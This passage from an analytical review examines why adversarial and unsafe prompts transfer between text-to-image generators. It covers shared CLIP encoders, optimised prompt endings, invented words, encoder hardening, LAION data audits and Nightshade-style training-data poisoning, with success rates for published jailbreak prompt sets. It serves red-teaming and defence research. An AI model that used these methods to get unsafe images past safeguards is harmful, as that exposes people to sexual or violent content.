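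Part of the remainder may come from similarities between the encoders. OpenCLIP uses CLIP's training method and tokenizer, and both were trained on captioned web images. The two generators were also trained on overlapping parts of LAION.

The endings themselves may explain more. Some contain relevant real words, such as a make of car in an ending meant to produce a car. Any encoder that learned from English captions would probably make the same association. Yang and colleagues also describe a four-word ending that replaced the car in a picture with a bird, while each word used alone left the car in place. They consider all four words unrelated to birds, although one is an ordinary term for birds' seasonal journeys.

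Tests on newer generators don't show the expected fall in success. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 all contain Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP encoder alongside others. MMA-Diffusion's optimised prompts worked on each of them 55% to 60% of the time, even though CLIP has a smaller role in some than in others. FLUX.2 has no CLIP encoder, so it would provide a test without overlap. If prompts optimised on CLIP worked as often on FLUX.2 as on FLUX.1, a shared encoder could not explain the transfer.

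### Prompts built from the encoder alone

MMP-Attack showed that access to an encoder can be enough to control a generator. Its search generated no images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet 81.8% of the pictures showed the intended change. An older method that also used only CLIP reached 14.2% at best, so the quality of the search mattered too.

An experiment by Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, helps explain why such strings exist. The team calculated the vectors of 100 ordinary captions. For each one, software then started from random tokens and searched for a text with a similar vector. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.x, the vectors of the texts it found had an average similarity of 0.89 to those of the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. But the texts contained only 34.4% of the original words. A vector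 evidently doesn't determine the wording of a prompt, so a string could produce a picture that a person wouldn't connect with it.

Two prompts can match on this one vector and still produce different pictures. These searches compared a single vector that summarizes the whole text, but Stable Diffusion uses a vector for every token, and those can differ even when the summaries are similar.

Yang and colleagues tested only one generator for each encoder, so their results don't show whether a prompt built using an encoder works on every generator that has it. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) is mainly about a safety method for fast generators, but some of its baseline figures are more relevant. Choi and Yoon ran published sets of unsafe prompts on FLUX.1-lite, a smaller version of FLUX.1, and on MeanFlow, a faster model distilled from FLUX.1-lite. The two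 models have the same architecture and presumably the same text encoders. The table gives the share of images that an automatic judge counted as harmful when neither model had any added protection.

| Prompt set | Prompts | FLUX.1-lite | MeanFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 79 | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 400 | 66.5% | 41.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 250 | 82.4% | 80.8% |

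The differences between the Ring-A-Bell rates are small enough that they could be chance. But the gap for MMA-Diffusion is 25 points, with a margin of error of about seven. If the encoders are the same, the gap must come from the generators, their settings or the judge's errors. So a prompt that suits an encoder doesn't necessarily work equally well on every generator that uses it.

These prompts also worked surprisingly often on FLUX.1-lite. Both methods fitted their prompts to CLIP, but in FLUX.1 CLIP supplies only a summary vector, while T5 supplies the vectors for individual tokens. The summary vector may be enough, or the prompts may contain enough plain language for T5 to represent the subject correctly. Choi and Yoon had no reason to run plain requests as a control, so their figures fit both explanations.

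### Failures inside the generator

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) searched with the whole generator, not just the encoder. They kept the subject's name in the prompt and added or replaced other words to make the subject disappear from the picture or blend with something else. The subjects came from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They counted a change as a success if a CLIP-based classifier no longer identified the subject.

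For short prompts such as "a photo of" something, the search succeeded for 91.1% of the categories, compared with 79.2% for random words. For longer descriptions, the figures were 81.2% and 41.4%. Short prompts are evidently easy to disrupt, and optimisation makes much more difference with long ones. The results don't include a failure rate for the unchanged prompts, so some of the successes may be ordinary mistakes by the generator or the classifier.

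Du and colleagues then tried some of the prompts on DALL·E 2 and Midjourney. In the appendix, they show 15 Midjourney images and ten DALL·E 2 images with the same kinds of confusion, but they give no success rate. DALL·E 2 also encodes prompts with CLIP, as *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) notes, so the DALL·E 2 images could support the shared-encoder explanation. Midjourney has not disclosed its encoder.

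However, the paper's analysis of causes suggests that the problem arises outside the text encoder. In one example, a prompt that mentioned both a mountain and a peafowl produced only the peafowl. To test whether the words were affecting each other inside the encoder, Du and colleagues encoded "a photo of a mountain" and "a photo of a peafowl" separately and gave the generator both sets of vectors, but the mountain still disappeared. They found that the peafowl's outline formed earlier in the denoising process, and they conclude that the subject that forms faster takes over the picture.

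In another example, a salmon and a feather merged into a feather shaped like a fish. The team reproduced this by starting a picture of a salmon and switching the prompt to a feather after about eight of the 50 steps. The generator filled the salmon's outline with a feather. When they switched to a magician, no magician appeared. Subjects with similar outlines can apparently merge during generation even if the encoder represents each one correctly.

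A third cause is ambiguity. Adding a ball to a prompt for a bat produced a baseball bat instead of the animal. This effect involves the encoder, but it would probably occur with any encoder trained on English, since the added word would mislead a person too.

These prompts could transfer between generators whose text encoders have nothing in common, because diffusion models generally form a picture's outlines before its details, and words such as "bat" are ambiguous in any set of training captions.

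### Invented words

Some of the earliest evidence about odd strings used as prompts came from DALL·E 2. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked the model for pictures containing written text, which it usually drew as gibberish. When they used some of this gibberish as a prompt, the results were surprisingly consistent. One two-word phrase usually produced birds, and another produced insects or other pests in about half of the images and mostly other animals in the rest.

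Daras and Dimakis called this a hidden vocabulary. They conjectured that the phrases exploit CLIP's text encoder, so that the vector for the bird phrase is close to the vector for "bird". They could not check this because they could only send prompts to DALL·E 2 and look at the pictures. They also asked whether Google's Imagen, which uses a language model as its encoder, would respond the same way. If the conjecture is right, the same phrases should usually fail on Imagen.

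Other researchers quickly disputed the claim. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* quotes the researcher Benjamin Hilton, whose best guess was "random chance". When Hilton asked for a 3D render, he got sea creatures and rocks instead of the insects. He also suggested that the bird phrase might look like the Latin name of a species. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* adds that the published pictures were hand-picked and that DALL·E 2 draws something whatever the prompt, so some apparent meanings may be accidental. But it calls these explanations incomplete, because removing single letters from the phrases changed the pictures in specific ways.

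*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) proposed a more precise version of the Latin explanation. CLIP splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces already in its vocabulary. The first word of the bird phrase contains the opening pieces of two bird families' scientific names. The phrase may therefore work because it contains fragments of real bird names, not because DALL·E 2 has its own language.

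Millière invented words by combining parts of the words for one subject in several European languages. Many produced the intended subject on DALL·E 2, and some also worked on DALL·E mini, which has a different design, training data and way of splitting words. Both models had probably learned to associate the same word fragments with the same subjects, since a shared encoder would not easily explain this result.

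The transfer was far from complete. On DALL·E mini, one invented word for a butterfly produced mushrooms, and words for birds and lizards produced houses. Another butterfly word worked on both models. Millière suggests that the houses may reflect the French appearance of the words, which would mean that DALL·E mini responded to their general form and DALL·E 2 to the fragments. The paper gives examples but no success rate, so it doesn't show how common either outcome is.

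Invented words can also influence the image when they contain no meaningful fragment. Millière found that words resembling Latin species names produced images of animals or plants, and words resembling German place names produced images of German-looking villages. A French-looking place name produced a historic town on DALL·E 2 and old portraits on DALL·E mini, so the association with France transferred between the models but the subject did not.

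A larger test on one model supports the idea that the form of a word matters. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) built 200 nonsense words from groups of sounds that English speakers associate with certain meanings, such as the "gl" in "glow" and "glitter". On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pictures from these words had an average consistency score of 0.371, compared with 0.209 for random strings, where 1 is perfect consistency. Fraser did not test other generators, but the captions that every developer collects contain English speakers' associations, so some of the effect might well carry over.

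Invented words get some of their effect from real language, even though they look as arbitrary as optimised strings. That part of the effect can transfer to a generator with a different text encoder.

### Why a prompt tuned on CLIP might work on DALL·E 3

There are two published examples of MMP-Attack working on DALL·E 3. In one, an ending added to the prompt replaced a person with a bird, and in the other, a different ending replaced a knife with a dog. Two examples can't establish a success rate, but they raise the question of how an ending tuned on CLIP could affect DALL·E 3 at all.

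DALL·E 3 may have used a text encoder similar to CLIP. OpenAI described using T5 in its research versions but did not confirm which encoder the commercial service used. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) identified the encoder that guides DALL·E 3's images as CLIP and found mismatches between how it represents a prompt and how DALL·E 3's language model interprets it.

Prompt rewriting could explain the transfer regardless of the encoder. If an ending contains words that people associate with birds, DALL·E 3's language model may rewrite the prompt as a fluent description of a bird. The encoder then receives a normal sentence, which any encoder could process. In that case, the ending works through its effect on the language model, and its fit to CLIP's vectors is irrelevant.

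The published pictures could also be due to chance. Random words almost never replaced one subject with another on Stable Diffusion, but the rate for DALL·E 3 is unknown, and its rewriting step could add subjects the user never requested. Researchers could separate these explanations by recording the rewritten prompts, which DALL·E 3's API used to return with each picture. If the rewritten prompt mentioned a bird, the encoder would not be the cause.

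### Replacing or hardening the encoder

A direct test of the encoder's role is to change it and leave everything else alone. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this with a method called LEAF, which retrains CLIP's text encoder to tolerate misspellings. For each text S, the training looks for a version S′ with one changed character that gives a large error,

‖f(S) − g(S′)‖²,

where f is the original encoder and g the new one. It then adjusts g to reduce the error. The new encoder learns to give a misspelled text nearly the same vector that the original gave the correct text, so it fits into an existing generator without further training. The team excluded misspellings that formed new English words, because those can really change the meaning of a sentence.

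When CLIP ViT-L/14 sorted news articles by topic, an adversarial change to one character reduced its accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%. With the new text encoder, accuracy under attack was 60.1%, and accuracy on unchanged text fell by only half a percentage point.

The team then put the hardened encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. They used software to find the misspellings that moved a caption's vector the furthest, and another CLIP model to measure how well the picture matched the correct caption. On Stable Diffusion XL, the hardened encoders gave clearly better matches whenever the caption contained an error. In five example captions with two characters changed in each, the original model drew something completely different for two. With hardened encoders, all five pictures resembled the intended ones, apart from errors such as the wrong number of objects.

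Since the rest of the generator stayed the same, the encoder must have caused much of the original sensitivity to misspellings. This is clearer evidence than any comparison between two commercial models, which differ in many ways. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested changed characters in harmless captions rather than unsafe prompts. They also did not study attacks that replace whole tokens, which are closer to the optimised endings in MMP-Attack.

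*ShieldCLIP* (2026) describes CLIP encoders retrained for safety and tests them with unsafe prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL, using LLaVA Guard to judge the images. On version 1.4, the share of harmful images was 1.2%, 1.1%, 1.3% and 0.0% on four sets of prompts. On both generators, *ShieldCLIP* had the lowest average rate of the methods compared.

This agrees with the third prediction, but it doesn't show that a shared encoder causes transfer. Every request has to pass through the encoder, so an encoder that no longer represents nudity will prevent the generator from drawing it, whether the request is an odd string or a plain sentence. The same limitation applies to the evidence from AdvUnlearn, the retrained encoder that was the hardest target in two transfer studies.

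LEAF is more useful for finding the cause because it aims to preserve the meaning of ordinary text, so a plain request for a harmful picture should still work with a LEAF encoder. If strings optimised on the original encoder stopped working, their effect must have depended on that encoder's particular weaknesses. The LEAF models are public, so researchers could test both kinds of prompt on Stable Diffusion XL with the original and hardened encoders.

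### How CLIP and T5 represent harmful prompts

If generators move from CLIP to language models such as T5, the encoder's weaknesses may change too. Choi and Yoon compared the two by measuring how similar their vectors for nudity-related prompts were to one another. The similarities were high in CLIP but much lower and more varied in T5.

A little geometry shows why this matters. If every vector has length 1 and m is the average vector of the group, the average similarity between two randomly chosen members is

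‖m‖².

Suppose this average is 0.64 in one encoder and 0.16 in another, so the average vector has length 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. In the first encoder, most of each harmful prompt's vector typically lies along one common direction, which a search for odd strings can aim for and a defence can subtract. In the second, the common direction accounts for much less of each vector, so both have a less well-defined target.

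Choi and Yoon attribute the difference to training. T5 learned from long passages of text and, unlike CLIP, spreads the meaning of a word across the vectors of neighbouring words. They argue that this is why defences that edit CLIP's vectors work poorly on FLUX.1.

Similarity scores from two encoders aren't on a common scale, which limits the comparison. One encoder may give high scores to any two texts, including harmless ones. A better measure is how much more similar harmful prompts are to one another than to harmless prompts in the same encoder.

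Tests of defences also gave mixed results. A method called STG, which adjusts the text vectors during generation, did not lower the success rate of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts on FLUX.1-lite (65.8% with STG, 64.6% without). But it reduced the rate for violence from 82.4% to 48.8%, so editing text vectors can work on a generator that relies mainly on T5. STG may have failed on nudity because it changes the vectors only when its detector, NudeNet, finds nudity in the unfinished picture, and NudeNet can miss it.

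The analysis suggests that strings built from an encoder alone would be harder to find for T5 than for CLIP, but Choi and Yoon did not search for any. It also does not establish whether the same would be true of the language models in FLUX.2, which have a different design from T5.

### Odd strings and fluent descriptions

The text encoder matters most for prompts whose effect has little to do with their meaning. Misspellings that ruin a picture clearly depend on it, since a hardened encoder repairs much of the damage. Optimised prompt endings depend on it in part. They can work when the search uses only the encoder, and they lose about a fifth to two-fifths of their effect when the encoder changes. The remaining effect probably comes from the real words and familiar fragments they contain.

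Fluent descriptions, by contrast, should transfer even between generators with entirely different encoders, because every good encoder represents them correctly. Brack and colleagues' results on the I2P prompts fit this, since DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5, had the same overall rate of flagged images as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

This limits how far a shared encoder can explain the results on commercial services. The prompts in the GenBreak and DREAM tests came from language models trained to write them, and are mostly readable descriptions. Their success on Leonardo or Midjourney is therefore weak evidence that those services use CLIP. Replacing CLIP with a newer encoder would also probably not protect a service from such prompts, and a more capable encoder might even make the generator follow them more closely.

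## Evidence on shared training data

Fluent descriptions often produce unsafe images on generators with quite different text encoders, so a shared encoder is unlikely to explain most of their transfer. They may also transfer because the generators were trained on similar web images and learned to link the same harmless words with violence or sex.

### How a harmless word acquires a harmful association

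Suppose newspapers heavily covered a battle in a fictional town called Karvel. Two developers independently collect pictures from the web, and the second later removes 90% of the violent ones from its set.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer B after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions that name Karvel | 1,000 | 400 | 292 |
| Of these, captions with a violent picture | 300 | 120 | 12 |
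| Share with a violent picture | 30% | 30% | 4.1% |
| Chance of a violent picture in three attempts | 66% | 66% | 12% |

The last row assumes that each generator reproduces the shares in its training data. Under this assumption, both unfiltered generators would often produce violent images when asked for a quiet street in Karvel. A search on A's generator would find this prompt, and the prompt would transfer to B's.

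Guidance could strengthen the association. The lift of violence is its share among pictures of Karvel divided by its share among all pictures. If 1% of all pictures in the unfiltered collections are violent, the lift is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30. In an idealised model, a guidance weight of 2 multiplies each kind of picture's share by its lift, then rescales the results to total 100%. This gives 0.30 × 30 = 9 for violent pictures and 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.5 for peaceful ones, so about 95% of the output would be violent. Filtering makes violence rarer everywhere, so its lift for Karvel stays high, and the same calculation gives about 65% violent output for the filtered collection. Real generators don't follow this rule exactly, but filtering may well achieve less than the raw counts suggest.

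Models from two developers can fail on the same prompts even if their training sets share no images, because both sets reflect the same news coverage. This could explain why DALL·E mini, whose developers hadn't used LAION, failed about as often as Stable Diffusion on the same fixed prompts.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested whether generators pick up such associations, using gender as the example. They used software to label the apparent gender of people in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned web images. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the accompanying pictures showed women. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 to generate up to 500 pictures of each role, stopping once they had 100 that each showed one person with a clear gender. In a linear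 fit, the share of women in the dataset's pictures of each role explained 64% of the variation in the share of women in version 1.1's pictures and 63% in version 1.4's.

Both versions were trained on parts of the larger LAION-5B, so counts from one collection predicted the behaviour of models trained on another. However, the two collections come from the same web archive and probably overlap. The correlation also doesn't show whether the associations came from the generator's training pictures or from those of its text encoder. CLIP was trained on web images too, and Girrbach and colleagues found similar gender associations in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. An encoder can therefore pass an association to a generator whose own training pictures lack it.

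The same study found harmful associations in the data. In captions with any of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than their overall share would predict, and people the software labelled as Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often. The team did not test whether generators reproduce these particular associations. Its results on race and model bias were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white.

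### Audits of the LAION datasets

LAION, a German nonprofit, released LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B in 2022. The datasets contain links to pictures on the public web and their captions, but not the pictures themselves.

Soon after the first release, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (*Multimodal datasets*, 2021) typed ordinary words for women, relatives and nationalities into a public search page for the dataset. Many of the results were pornographic. The search page used CLIP to choose pictures, so CLIP's associations could have been the cause. To check, the team searched all 413.9 million captions for three everyday words for groups of people. The words appeared in 34,516, 37,769 and 16,766 captions. In 34.1%, 28.2% and 16.4% of these cases, the caption or the web address also contained one of seven terms the team associated with sexual content.

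The data explanation requires this pattern, but the percentages are probably too high. One of the seven terms was "hot", which a simple string match also finds inside "photo" and "hotel". The audit gives no rate for captions in general, so it doesn't show how much higher the rates for these three words were. LAION's automatic label marked only about 5% of the matching entries as unsafe. Some of the rest were presumably harmless, but Birhane and colleagues argue that the label was also unreliable.

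Later audits examined whether a larger collection would dilute the problem. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) used a text classifier to score 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) covers the same two collections and reports a somewhat higher rate of such language in the larger one. It also notes that nearly 30% of the image-caption pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates, so a widely copied picture can strengthen an association repeatedly. However, these audits scored captions, and a hateful caption can accompany an innocent picture.

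The most serious finding was suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a Stanford Internet Observatory report, Thiel (2023) compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's pictures with those of known abuse images, looked for similar pictures nearby in the dataset, and used classifiers to find further candidates. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*, the search found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed about a third of them.

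In August 2024, after working with Stanford and two child-protection organisations, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links. That is fewer than one in 2.6 million of the original's more than 5.85 billion entries. Removing illegal images was necessary for other reasons, but such a small change would hardly affect the dataset's ordinary associations with sex or violence. It also left existing models unchanged. When the Stanford report came out in December 2023, Thiel urged platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, according to Fortune (2023).

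### Which generators learned from the same pictures

Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x and DeepFloyd IF were trained on parts of LAION-5B. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names LAION as a source for Midjourney too. Stable Diffusion XL's developers used an internal dataset, and the makers of most newer generators don't name their datasets. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) describes the abuse images in LAION-5B as an extreme case of a wider problem: AI developers lack clear records of their training data or don't share them.

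Without such records, nobody outside the companies can check whether a prompt transferred from Stable Diffusion to DALL·E 3 because both were trained on the same images. If the developers published only how often common words accompany sexual or violent images, researchers could test this explanation without seeing the images.

A model trained on another generator's pictures may also pick up some of that generator's unwanted associations, even without training on the web images behind them. Public datasets now contain millions of pictures made with FLUX and Midjourney, and both Google and Black Forest Labs list synthetic material among their sources.

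### Planting an association in the data

An audit can show that an association exists in the training data, but only an experiment can show that the data causes a generator's behaviour. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Nightshade*, planting false associations in training data (poisoning). They developed Nightshade to help artists discourage companies from using their work without permission. Their examples were harmless, such as making a model draw a cow when the user asked for a car.

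Nightshade slightly alters the pixels of a car photograph so that a generator's image encoder represents it as a cow. The photograph still looks ordinary, and its caption is accurate. A model that trains on enough of these images learns to connect the word "car" with the features of a cow.

The team made poisoned images with each of four models and added 200 of them to the training data of each. It trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images from Conceptual Captions and further trained the other three, which were existing models, on 100,000 pairs from LAION. The table gives the share of pictures that no longer showed the requested subject or style, according to a CLIP-based classifier. For unpoisoned models, this share was below 8%.

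| Poisoned images made with | New model | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The attack succeeded 72% to 90% of the time even when a different model generated the poisoned images. Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF have different text encoders and generate images differently, yet images made with either one disrupted the other. A small amount of common data is therefore enough to make different generators fail on the same word. But the classifier counted any wrong subject as a success, so the table doesn't show how often the models made the same mistake.

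Shan and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the attack, pairing unaltered pictures of one subject with captions for another, without tailoring them to any model. With 1,000 such pairs, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three existing models. This version is closer to what happens naturally because mislabelled pictures are common on the web, although it is uncommon for a thousand of them to have the same error.

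The planted associations also spread to related words. With 100 poisoned images, the attack on Stable Diffusion XL succeeded 85% of the time for the targeted word and 76% for its closest neighbours, such as "puppy" for "dog". The rate for unrelated words was 5%, about the same as for a clean model. If natural associations spread in the same way, a harmless word could produce harmful pictures even if it rarely appeared with them in the training data.

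Natural data is much less concentrated than the data in these experiments. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, a popular part of LAION-5B. At that rate, the 100,000 pairs used for further training would include about 100 with the word, so 200 poisoned images would outnumber them two to one. The poisoned images also came at the end of training and all pushed the model toward the same wrong subject. Pictures on the web that share a caption word vary widely, so their effects partly cancel out.

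On the other hand, natural associations can involve far more pictures. LAION-Aesthetic has 600 million image-text pairs, so a word that appears in 0.04% of them has 240,000 pictures. More than 92% of nouns are rarer than that. The *Nightshade* attack worked better on rare subjects, which have fewer correct examples to compete with the false ones. If natural data works the same way, prompts that depend on unusual words should transfer especially well between models trained on similar pictures. Neither *Nightshade* nor the LAION audits tested this prediction.

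### Removing harmful pictures

If harmful training images cause these failures, removing the images should reduce them. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers filtered pornographic images out of its training data, did slightly better than version 1.4 on sexual prompts in Brack and colleagues' tests. But the developers had also replaced the text encoder, which could have caused some of the difference.

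The filtering made little difference to *ART*, the search for harmless-looking prompts. In the sexual category, 61.1% of the prompts that passed the text detectors succeeded on version 1.5 and 61.7% on the filtered version 2.1. The search wrote new prompts for each version and may have found different weaknesses in the filtered model, so these figures are weak evidence on whether filtering reduces transfer. *ART* suggests a data explanation only for a side result, the erratic effects of changing the image size or guidance weight on success. It offers the distribution of the training data as a "guess" at the cause, without examining that data.

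Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a much better test by training the same image model repeatedly and changing only its training pictures. The full collection had 7.94 million pictures made with FLUX and Midjourney, of which LLaVA Guard flagged 1.2% as unsafe. Each trained model generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 from prompts on harmful subjects and 1,000 from safe prompts. The team also repeated the main comparison with three text encoders, including SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to avoid unsafe concepts.

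| Text encoder | Unsafe output, flagged pictures removed | Unsafe output, full collection |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Removing the flagged pictures from the training data lowered the rate by three to four points whichever encoder the model used, so training pictures affect safety independently of the encoder. Results varied between training runs, especially when the flagged pictures were removed. But over five runs of each kind with T5-Gemma, the rate averaged 17.7% with filtering and 21.8% without it, a similar difference.

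Adding unsafe pictures raised the rate to 25.5% when they made up 5% of the collection and to 26.4% when they made up 9.6%. The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to a rate of 20.6% in a collection of eight million and 26.2% in a collection of one million. This fits the Karvel example, where the two unfiltered generators behave alike because the share of violent pictures is the same.

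However, filtering only reduced the failure rate on prompts about harmful subjects from 22.8% to 18.3%, so about 80% of these failures did not depend on the flagged pictures. LLaVA Guard might have missed some unsafe pictures, but the overall rate was still 13.6% when the team kept only pictures that all four judges rated safe. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator can combine elements of safe pictures into unsafe ones. A model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid separately can presumably draw them together on request. That would allow prompts to transfer between generators whose training data share no harmful pictures.

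The results for safe prompts fit the word-association explanation less well. About 1% of these prompts produced an unsafe picture, regardless of the share of unsafe pictures in the training data. If harmful associations with harmless words were common, the rate should have risen with that share. But each model produced only 5 to 15 unsafe pictures from safe prompts, too few to reveal an effect limited to a handful of words, which are the words an automated search looks for.

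The effect of filtering also depended on the subject. Removing the flagged pictures cut nudity from 4.5% to 2.7% of all output, while hateful images went from 0.45% to 0.57%, a difference that could be chance. A model probably has to be trained on nude images to produce them well, whereas hatefulness often depends on how ordinary elements are combined. Similar training data is therefore a more plausible cause of transfer for sexual prompts than for hateful ones.

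Developers can lose the benefit of filtering when they train a model further. After the team trained the filtered model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that the four judges considered safe, its rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The team suggests that the extra training made the model more capable and realistic. Something similar may be happening across the industry. In the paper's comparison of 17 open models released between 2022 and early 2026, the overall rate of unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year, but nudity stayed flat, perhaps because developers mainly filter sexual content.

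These experiments don't show how a model trained only on licensed pictures would behave. One version of the model was trained on 1.5 million real photographs, and its rate was 23.1% even after filtering, but about a fifth of those photographs came from a Creative Commons collection and another fifth from LAION. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX and provided computing for the study. The company has an interest in how much responsibility falls on training data, but researchers can apply for access to the team's models, pictures and safety labels.

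Those files would allow a direct test of whether shared data causes transfer. The paper gives only overall rates, which don't show whether the same prompts failed on each model. Researchers could take the prompts that failed on one model trained on the full collection and count how many also failed on a second model trained on the same data, and how many failed on the filtered model. If many more failed on the second model than on the filtered one, and the gap was smaller for ordinary prompts on the same subjects, the shared pictures would be the likely cause.
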